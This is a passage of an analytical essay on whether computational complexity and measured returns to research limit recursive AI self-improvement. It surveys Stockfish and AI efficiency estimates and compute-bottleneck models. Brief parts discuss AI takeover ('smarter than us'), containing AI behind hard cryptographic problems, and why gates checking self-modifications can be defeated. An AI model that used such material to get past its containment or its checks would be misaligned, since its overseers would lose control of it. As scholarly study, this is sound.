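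Gwern argues that better code and specialised chips can bring speedups of several orders of magnitude, on top of any extra computers the AI obtains. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how fast the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, as shown in the rows of the budget table. If it grows quadratically, a million times the computing power solves problems a thousand times larger. If it doubles with each unit of size, a million times the computing power adds only about 20 units. A million copies of the AI would add no more than that, because together they do at most a million times the computation. Step 3 is therefore wrong for most problems in P, but close to right for problems that only exponential methods can solve, provided that the stronger machine doesn't find a better method.

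### Small advantages, repeated

Contrary to step 4, a slightly better solution can bring a much greater reward, especially in competition. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of revenue gains a major advantage if it plans its routes 1 or 2 percent more efficiently.

This objection gives less support to Good's argument, because the speed of a feedback loop in machine design depends on the size of each improvement and the resources needed for the next one, rather than on who wins a close contest. Laboratories do compete, but a design that is 1 percent better than a rival's may capture the whole market and still speed up the next round of research by only about 1 percent.

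Small advantages also accumulate, which undermines step 5. By the Elo formula, the chess program Komodo should have scored about 94 percent in 2016 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches if every game were an independent win or loss. Advantages multiply when success depends on several abilities at once. If the results of five stages multiply, an agent that is 10 percent better at each stage produces 61 percent more.

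Step 7 can fail even if all the earlier steps are true. A computer simulation of a human brain might solve no larger problems than the person simulated, but people could run copies of it on every computer they could spare. Gwern finds it hard to believe that billions of such minds would change the world little. Again, this is a reason to expect large consequences from AI, but it doesn't show whether each generation of AI would arrive sooner than the last.

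### The same limits for people and machines

If P and NP differ, the limit on solving NP problems quickly presumably applies to brains as well as computers. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who considers whether P equals NP highly relevant to AI but uninformative about any difference between people and machines. Aaronson writes that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect heuristics better than the ones evolution gave people. A proof that P equals NP might lead to such robots sooner, but it wouldn't guarantee them.

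A problem that is provably hard for every algorithm is no easier when a mathematician writes the algorithm. Mathematicians do earn their living by finding better methods for cases that computers couldn't handle before. But to conclude that this work will stay human, Myhrvold has to assume that machines can't find such methods themselves, and no theorem about hard problems implies that. Gwern adds that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does best, are hard in the same formal sense.

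The limits that people and AIs share don't determine which is stronger. In a forum discussion of the essay, someone suggested that AI might never master predicting chaotic systems. Gwern answered that an AI might control such a system instead of predicting it. Gwern also rejected the reply that people can't do the hard tasks either, because Naam could agree and conclude that people and AIs are equally powerful. Answering Naam requires evidence about speed, resources and heuristics, which complexity classes don't describe.

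### What stays out of reach

Some goals are impossible for any computer, however intelligent the program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A self-improving machine couldn't decide this either, nor could it play perfect chess on arbitrarily large boards in polynomial time. Ord notes in his paper for Forethought that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. He warns that some writers assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

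These results apply to precisely stated problems. Aaronson notes that computer science has a standard for showing that something is impossible, and he criticises an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet against recursive self-improvement for falling far short of it. Felten doesn't have to meet that standard, because he claimed only that chess-like returns are plausible. But complexity theory can't confirm or refute his argument without a precise definition of "designing a better machine". *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that once people make such claims precise, the theory will probably be mostly irrelevant to what AI can do.

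That goes too far for problems that only exponential methods can solve. Against a good cipher, an attacker can do little better than try every key, and each added bit doubles the number of keys. A computer a trillion times faster can search keys that are 40 bits longer. The defender can add those 40 bits with almost no extra computation, so the defender gains when both sides get faster computers.

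Keith Adams, who writes that he worked on starting the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, wants to build AI safety on this asymmetry. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he objects that forecasts of superintelligence rest on a word without a technical definition and usually grant the machine godlike powers of computation from the outset. Complexity theory, by contrast, classifies problems in a way that applies to every possible solver. Adams proposes surrounding AI systems with hard problems, as cryptographers do with secrets. He also expects natural problems to constrain an AI in much the same way they constrain people.

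Adams is right that a barrier of this kind would not weaken as the machine got smarter, if the problem really is hard. But NP-hardness alone doesn't provide such a barrier, because most instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every instance, so they choose them for that purpose and test them for years. Problems that arise in nature haven't been selected this way, so they are less dependable barriers. An intruder can also bypass a cipher without breaking it. Gwern lists ways the NSA, an American intelligence agency, has done this, including intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. Adams doesn't claim to have worked out how to use cryptography to make AI safe.

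Other recent sceptical papers combine complexity arguments with other limits. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists theoretical limits on self-improvement together with diminishing returns and the difficulty of evaluating the changes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but argues that in open-ended settings an AI also needs meaningful data, which computation alone can't provide.

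This is a serious objection that complexity theory doesn't address, because the theory measures how many steps it takes to get from a given input to an answer, not how long it takes to obtain the input. The objection may apply to some parts of machine design more than others. Writing code is on the paper's list of tasks where computing power helps, but finding out how a new AI system behaves in the world may take experiments that no amount of calculation can replace.

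## Whether designing a better learning machine is itself intractable

Felten's argument depends on how hard it is to design a better machine, but the hardness results for chess, round trips and ciphers concern problems that a machine might have to solve. Complexity theorists have no general theory of how hard it is to design better machines, though they have studied some precise problems that resemble that task.

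### Small circuits and three-node networks

A circuit combines simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, to turn input bits into an output bit. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a table with the right output for each describes the task completely. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates can reproduce a given table. It is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed circuit row by row, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a version with blanks in the table is NP-hard, using a reduction that involves random choices. A circuit may give either output where the table has a blank, much as a learning program has to fit its training examples but can give any answer on other inputs.

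Training a neural network is a similar problem, and it is hard even for surprisingly small networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three nodes, two of which receive all n inputs and pass their outputs to the third. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the right answer for every example in a given list.

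The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. With n inputs, each example is a point in n-dimensional space, and each of the two lower nodes divides that space with a flat boundary. There are at most about Nⁿ ways to divide N points with one such boundary, so a computer could try them all if n were 2 or 3, but not if n were 100. A single node is easy to train with any number of inputs, because finding its weights is a standard problem called linear programming.

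### Why larger networks are easier to train

Blum and Rivest's theorem applies to a network that is fixed in advance and must perfectly fit any possible list of examples, but an engineer can choose a different network. For N different examples, the engineer can build a layer of N nodes that have random weights and respond smoothly to their inputs, plus an output node that adds up their responses using N weights of its own. Matching all the examples then means solving N equations for the N output weights. These equations almost always have a solution, and a computer can find it in about N³ steps, which is about a billion steps for 1,000 examples.

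The larger network is easier to train because so many settings of its weights fit the examples. Blum and Rivest described a related effect, in which a network is hard to train until one switches to a more powerful representation. Engineers adjust the weights in all layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Around 2018, several groups of theorists proved that gradient descent reaches a perfect fit if the network is wide enough, although their proofs assumed much wider networks than people use.

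Fitting the examples doesn't guarantee good answers to new ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image-recognition networks could fit pictures with random labels, where there was no pattern to learn. Good performance on new pictures therefore also depends on the structure of real images and on how well it suits the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. Theorists can't yet say in general how well a given network will learn a given kind of data. The 1988 theorem remains true, but it was a poor guide to how far neural networks would get.

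### A proof about learning human-like behaviour

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, made a much broader claim, that no method can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as the work requires. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, to find a program A no longer than K bits that satisfies

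Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might display in situation s. If people might respond in 5 ways out of 100, a random choice is human-like 5 percent of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method only has to succeed with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

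Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a source of n-bit inputs labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either an efficient program of at most k bits labels every input correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. Hirahara's 2022 work shows that this is intractable, under the usual assumption that NP contains problems with no fast algorithm, even a randomised one.

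Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times, which produces many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats coin tossing, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise answer that none does.

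If a perfect program exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program that beats chance. If no perfect program exists, no program beats chance. A fast solution to AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which would contradict Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like only in careless tests. They reject building a mind in parts, because if people could tractably build and combine the parts, they would have solved the intractable problem. They also argue that real engineers face a harder task than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data.

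### Guerzhoy's objections

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the informal description uses D for the distribution that generates human behaviour, while the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because its examples may come from any such distribution, and a method that learned human behaviour might fail on most of these distributions.

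Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would "show" that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which computers do well. Guerzhoy adds that it would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is clearly possible. Human behaviour also has structure that narrows the possibilities. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess.

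Van Rooij has pointed out that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy answers that these still include many that nobody has found in human behaviour, such as those with labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose input can't feasibly be recovered from its output. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which doesn't imply that every such method fails on human behaviour. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-complete, but a particular satisfiability problem is easy if each of its conditions involves only two variables.

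For the same reason, the theorem doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with any distribution may make it much harder.

Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to allow for learning methods whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour. One might look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, since people can carry out complicated algorithms. For instance, nobody could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but only because the data don't include the key. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

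His main objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues explain the apparent success of AI systems by saying that the systems fail the low standard in their theorem, but this assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour, which is the point in dispute. The standard also describes how performance changes as n grows, so it can't be applied to a single system tested at one size. Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, and a machine could improve chips or training methods without being human-like.

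### Optimal algorithms and their constants

Other theorems describe the fastest algorithm one could hope for. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a method called universal search for problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs every possible program at once, giving each program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time. It checks each output and stops at the first right answer. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin's method takes at most about 2^l × t steps, even though nobody knows which program that is.

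The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so complexity theorists regard Levin's method as essentially as good as the best program. But in practice the factor can be enormous. Even for a program of 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, it is 2^100, or about 10^30.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5 and extended the result to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm divides its time among three activities. It spends 10 percent listing all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10 percent calculating those limits for the case at hand, and 80 percent running the program with the lowest limit so far. For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

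5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p(x)) + c_p

where t_p(x) is the proven limit for p, time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d_p and c_p don't depend on x. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n by n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known alternative takes a multiple of n^2.81. If a much faster method exists, and a proof of its speed exists too, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, although nobody has discovered it.

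The constant c_p includes the time to find the proof, which is more than 40 × 2^(L+1) steps for a proof of L bits. Even a very short proof of 1,000 bits would take more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

If one ignores such constants, self-improvement can gain almost nothing over Hutter's algorithm on any precisely defined problem. People could write that algorithm down today, and no machine, however intelligent, could find a provably correct program with an easily calculated time limit that was more than five times as fast on all large inputs. But every input anyone will ever use is far too small for this to matter, so all practical progress comes from reducing what the theorem treats as constants. Hutter's result neither implies nor rules out an intelligence explosion.

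Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs, taking for instance only the logarithm of the time. This does not guarantee endless self-improvement, because, as Hutter notes, no algorithm can generate the sequence of ever faster programs, and the programs get longer. A faster program may also save time only on enormous inputs. Hutter's algorithm avoids the theorem by considering only programs that have a proof of correctness.

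None of these theorems gives a rate of improvement. Levin and Hutter bounded the time needed to solve a problem, and Blum proved that a faster program exists. Whether progress accelerates depends on how long a machine would take to find each improvement, which remains an open question.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's later overview of AI's history, the axioms also include whatever its builders know about its surroundings. The program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve its goal better than continuing to search, and makes the rewrite once it finds one. Schmidhuber proved that every such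 rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good only in the short run.

The guarantee assumes true axioms and covers only what follows from them. Schmidhuber claims in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find a useful one either. This would be true if people also needed a proof, but engineers test changes and keep the ones that work. The model also puts no useful limit on the time between rewrites. A Gödel machine could improve itself once in the first hour and then search for a million years without finding another proof.

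Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) gives a model that does measure speed. Each program in a finite set generates other programs with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, and a newly generated program replaces the current one if its score is lower. In one of Wang's examples, the second-best program generates the best one three quarters of the time, so its score is 4/3. Another program generates the best one a quarter of the time and the second-best a quarter of the time, so its score is 8/3.

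In simulations with up to about a million programs as possible designs, the number of steps rose only with the logarithm of the number of designs, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of steps. This is what an optimist about self-improvement would hope for.

But this result depends mostly on the score function. Almost every program in the simulation could propose between 10 and 100 others, or 55 on average, so chains of about four proposals could in principle lead to nearly all of the million programs. The scores show which proposals lead towards the best program. Wang computed them in advance, and acknowledges that this takes longer than trying every program to find the best. A real system would have to estimate how good a program is at producing better programs, and Wang leaves that problem open.

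Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic procedure can make this judgement perfectly. They consider a gate, a program that looks at the current system and a proposed replacement and always stops with a decision to accept or reject. Suppose that a gate accepts every real improvement and nothing else, that a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the current program scores 0. Someone can then write a replacement that runs the gate on the current program and its own code, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts a replacement that scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1.

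The construction resembles the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, in which a program also contradicts a prediction about itself. Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that make random choices and are wrong in at most a third of cases, and to procedures that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals containing at least one.

A perfect gate is possible if each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, because the gate can test every proposal. But it then measures performance within the time limit, which may differ from the performance people care about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

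Their impossibility theorem applies to a gate that must judge every possible program correctly, including programs written to defeat it. A gate that accepted only replacements it could verify would reject some good ones but might still approve a long series of real improvements. The theorem doesn't limit how long that series could be or how quickly the improvements could come.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether agents can keep learning if they change their own learning methods whenever the change improves their results on the evidence they have. Such changes can widen the range of models the agent might adopt. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) states that the agent therefore keeps guarantees that hold for every data distribution only if the capacity of those models stays bounded. Capacity is roughly the number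 of examples a family of models can fit whatever the labels are. But image networks that can fit random labels still recognise new photographs, so losing those guarantees doesn't mean losing the ability to learn from the distributions that occur.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and classed only 60 as work on foundations, limits and safety. They describe a result by Chien-Ping Lu that a finite amount of internal self-modification can't raise a system to a higher level of computability, where it could decide whether any given program will stop. All ordinary computers have had this limit since the 1940s and have still improved enormously. Chen and colleagues also report an argument by Hector Zenil that a language model can't improve without limit by training on its own output, unless it keeps receiving outside information or gains the ability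 to build symbolic models. Zenil's argument is a more practical concern, but AI researchers get outside information whenever they run an experiment.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that a system can keep modifying itself only if its first version has a particular structure that lets it inspect itself. The conjecture doesn't predict how fast the modification would proceed.

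### Evolution and luck

The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that designing a general intelligence may be intractable even though evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. It treats the design problem as a search for the program of a given length that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the length. Evolution would then have needed extraordinary luck, but in a large enough universe such luck occurs somewhere. Any beings able to ask about it will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however small the chance was, so its success on Earth would not show that the design problem is tractable.

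The essay divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by luck. Engineers would have to copy the hard part from the human brain, and a self-improving machine could improve only the easy part. If this were true, it would be a stronger reason than Felten's to doubt an intelligence explosion, because much of the machine's design could not be improved.

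The argument about observers weakens the inference that the problem is easy because evolution solved it. But the argument is equally compatible with an easy problem, so the case for difficulty depends on the conjecture about exponential work. The essay supports that conjecture mainly by pointing to resemblances between general intelligence and NP-complete problems. Commenters pointed out that a human-level program could still be within reach despite exponential growth, and that engineers need any program that works, not the best or shortest one. The essay's author accepted the point about growth and called the argument "handwaving".

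Other animals provide evidence that luck of this kind can't explain away. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noted that crows and octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours long ago, also evolved impressive problem-solving abilities. Human observers would exist whether or not those animals were clever, so their abilities suggest that some components of intelligence are not extremely improbable. They can't show the same for the last steps, which only humans took.

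According to the essay, the hard part includes finding patterns that language or logic can express, across many subjects. Language models now do much of this. They learned from text that people wrote, so a defender of the essay could say that the models' developers copied the hard part instead of creating it from scratch. Even if that is right, the copying took far less work than the reverse engineering of the brain that the essay expected, and the essay doesn't prove that further training can't improve on the copy.

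### What a theorem would have to cover

Complexity theory can't currently answer Felten's question. Someone would first have to define the design problem precisely, including the kinds of designs that machines will actually encounter, and then prove how the computation needed for the next improvement grows as machines get better. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) supplies part of a definition. It calls the recursive gain positive if a system helps build a successor that needs less work for a similar further improvement, or that improves more with the same resources. One could test a particular pair of systems against this definition, but it doesn't describe how the work changes over a long series of them.

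Proving that the work must grow quickly would probably be very difficult even with a complete definition. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of n input bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 10^28 gates for 100 bits. But the best proven lower bound for a specific function in NP is about 3.1n gates, or 310 for 100 bits, though theorists believe that some of these functions need vastly more.

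A proof that machine design has chess-like returns would need a lower bound of this kind that holds for every possible design method. Showing that returns are better would require only one method that keeps finding improvements with modest resources.

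## Measured returns to AI research, and the limit set by computing power

Nobody has proved how quickly machine design gets harder, but the history of research provides some evidence. Researchers can estimate the returns parameter r by comparing the effort put into a technology with the improvement that followed. Most estimates for AI software are somewhat above the threshold of 1, though with wide margins of error. They come from a period when laboratories had more computing power every year, so they may overstate what a growing number of AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

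### Research effort and progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive. They measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in the American economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that American research input grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year. Over the whole period, research input grew nearly thirtyfold and productivity about two and a half times.

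Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the estimated r is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. If AI systems did all the research, and each improvement increased their number in proportion, progress would speed up with returns like those for chips and slow down with returns like those for the economy.

François Chollet wrote in his 2017 essay against recursive self-improvement that scientific progress is "measurably linear". He considered science perhaps the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI. He judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics is not moving much faster than it did in 1920. Research effort has grown exponentially, so if he is right, science resembles Felten's chess example.

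In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human institutions for the pattern. A person's brain can't hold all of a field's knowledge, and every new researcher has to learn it from scratch, whereas a program can be copied. He also rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, because the world economy has grown exponentially.

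The world economy is a good counterexample to that claim. Yudkowsky's explanation of slow science is weaker, because the chip industry also needed far more research to keep up its pace, even though competition gave its companies strong reasons not to waste effort. Nobody has a unit for measuring half a century of progress in physics, so Chollet's claim that progress is "linear" means little more than that both halves of the century seem equally impressive.

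### How to estimate r

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For the American economy, this gives 1.41 / 5.15, or 0.27.

This method works if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. Progress in a young field can be fast because easy improvements remain, and dividing the growth rates then overestimates the value. Erdil and colleagues, who were researchers at Epoch AI, therefore prefer to fit the research equation itself, with a term for chance. They estimate the values of the exponents l (for research effort) and b (for the growing difficulty of finding ideas) that best fit the data, then divide l by b.

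Estimating the two exponents separately requires periods in which effort and efficiency moved differently. In the American data they rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so for this purpose 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. The best fit gives an r of about 0.25, but Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that l is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

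Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from spending on intellectual property and the wages of educated men, which may be a poor measure of the work that raises productivity. If so, the thirtyfold growth in their estimate doesn't show that ideas got harder to find. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other fields in Bloom's study, and they cite critics who object especially to the measure of research behind Moore's law. The eighteen-fold figure therefore depends on what counts as chip research.

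### Returns to developing Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on computer chess. Their study of Stockfish measures the returns to designing a chess program, not the returns to searching more deeply with a finished one.

They measured improvement by how much less computing power Stockfish needs to reach a given strength. They divided each gain in Elo by about 143 and took the exponential, so that 99 points count as a doubling of efficiency. This resembles ExpElo, but here the scale has a practical meaning, because a program that is twice as efficient needs half the computing time to play equally well. They measured research effort as the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers where developers try out proposed changes. The data cover 2013 to 2024, with 255 measurements of efficiency.

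The fitted value of l is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress about 31 percent faster. The value of b is 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency made progress from the same number of tests about 28 percent slower. The ratio of l to b, r, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data are also compatible with an r of 1.

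Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different r, about 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. According to the fitted equation, if tests kept growing at 23 percent a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19 percent a year.

Suppose Stockfish developed itself, and each doubling of its efficiency also doubled the number of tests. With the fitted exponents, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the one before. If the first took a year, efficiency would increase a thousandfold in about 13 years. Linear growth at the initial rate would take about a thousand years. So even with r estimated to be below 1, the returns to designing a chess program are far better than Felten's comparison suggests.

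The result is sensitive to the conversion from Elo to efficiency. If doubling the computing power adds fewer than 99 points, the same rating gains represent more doublings of efficiency, and r rises in proportion. It reaches 1 when a doubling adds about 82 points. In ten-second games, for instance, Stockfish 17 led version 14 by 108 points, which converts to a factor of about two in computing power, but version 14 needed about six times as long to catch up. If the conversion were that far off throughout, r would be about 2.

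The estimate calls for caution for other reasons too. Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020 caused a large jump, and one such event can strongly affect the estimate. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas would explain some of the progress that the equation attributes to testing. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how many hours the programmers worked or how good they were. It is closer to a count of experiments, which require computers.

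### Estimates for other software

Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of progress for four other fields. They counted the people who had published papers on each subject and estimated r by Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the data.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
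| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability programs | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for satisfiability programs excludes values below 1. The evidence for that result is especially thin, because its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual figure for Moore's law. The intervals also depend on the assumptions that the research equation is correct and that the number of authors measures effort well, so the real uncertainty is larger.

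Eth and Davidson give the most weight to progress in language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research. Epoch estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running models of equal performance had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running a model.

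These rates vary greatly by field. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. A broader survey of algorithms found essentially no improvement in close to half of its categories, even for large problems. Researchers probably measure progress most often in fields that have had a lot of it, so it is risky to use the AI figures to predict progress in whatever method comes next.

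Eth and Davidson start their estimate of r at 1.4, the value for image recognition, and mention an unpublished Epoch analysis that suggests at least as high a value for language models. They argue that these figures leave out gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software around a model, which combine with better training and might double r. Counting new capabilities, and not just old ones achieved with less computing power, might double it again. Their best guess is between about 1 and 4. Laboratories kept adding computers throughout this period, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for AI researchers working on fixed hardware.

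At the bottom of that range, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last, if researchers never duplicated one another's work. At the top, it would take about 0.7 times as long. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that either outcome is possible. The adjustments are their own judgements, and affect the result more than the original measurement does.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The group includes Eth and Davidson, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if AI systems did all the work, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

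That date depends heavily on where r lies within the range. If efficiency doubles in six months at the start and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the research equation gives about 1.4 years for an r of 1.9, but almost four years for an r of 1.2.

### Why the estimates are fragile

The number of researchers and the amount of computing power increased together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers every two years and the computing power for research every six months. If only researchers count as input, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of input, so r is 2. If the input is an equally weighted mixture of researchers and computing power, it doubles 1.25 times a year, so r is 0.8.

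If AI systems replace the researchers while the stock of computers stays the same, doubling the number of researchers raises the mixture by only half a doubling, so the number to compare with the threshold is 0.4. The same invented history has now produced three answers, and progress accelerates only under the first.

A count of researchers is also a poor measure of effort. When a field becomes popular, the average newcomer may be less able than the researchers already in it. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only the developers of leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group may have grown much faster because it began with so few people, and counting only that group would then give a lower r.

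Efficiency is no easier to measure. A new method may save a lot of computing power in a large model and almost none in a small one, so no single figure describes the improvement. The estimates also mix different kinds of efficiency. The one for image recognition is based on the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a set of computers can run depends on the computing power each one needs while running.

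Even an accurate average of past returns might not hold later. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have let researchers make new, easy discoveries that worked only at the larger scale. On fixed hardware, researchers would stop getting these new opportunities. Eth and Davidson also argue that r is more likely to be above 1 if AI systems take over AI research soon, because people will have made fewer of the possible improvements by then.

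### A ceiling on the speed of research

To find out whether a new training method works, a laboratory usually has to train a model with it, and this takes computing power. Sceptics argue that a million extra AI researchers would therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula from economics called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

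Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K the computing power for experiments, and L the amount of research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits the speed of progress.

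Suppose that K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the speed approaches

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. No number of AI researchers could then make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. The next table gives the speed for other values, again with equal weights:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
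|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
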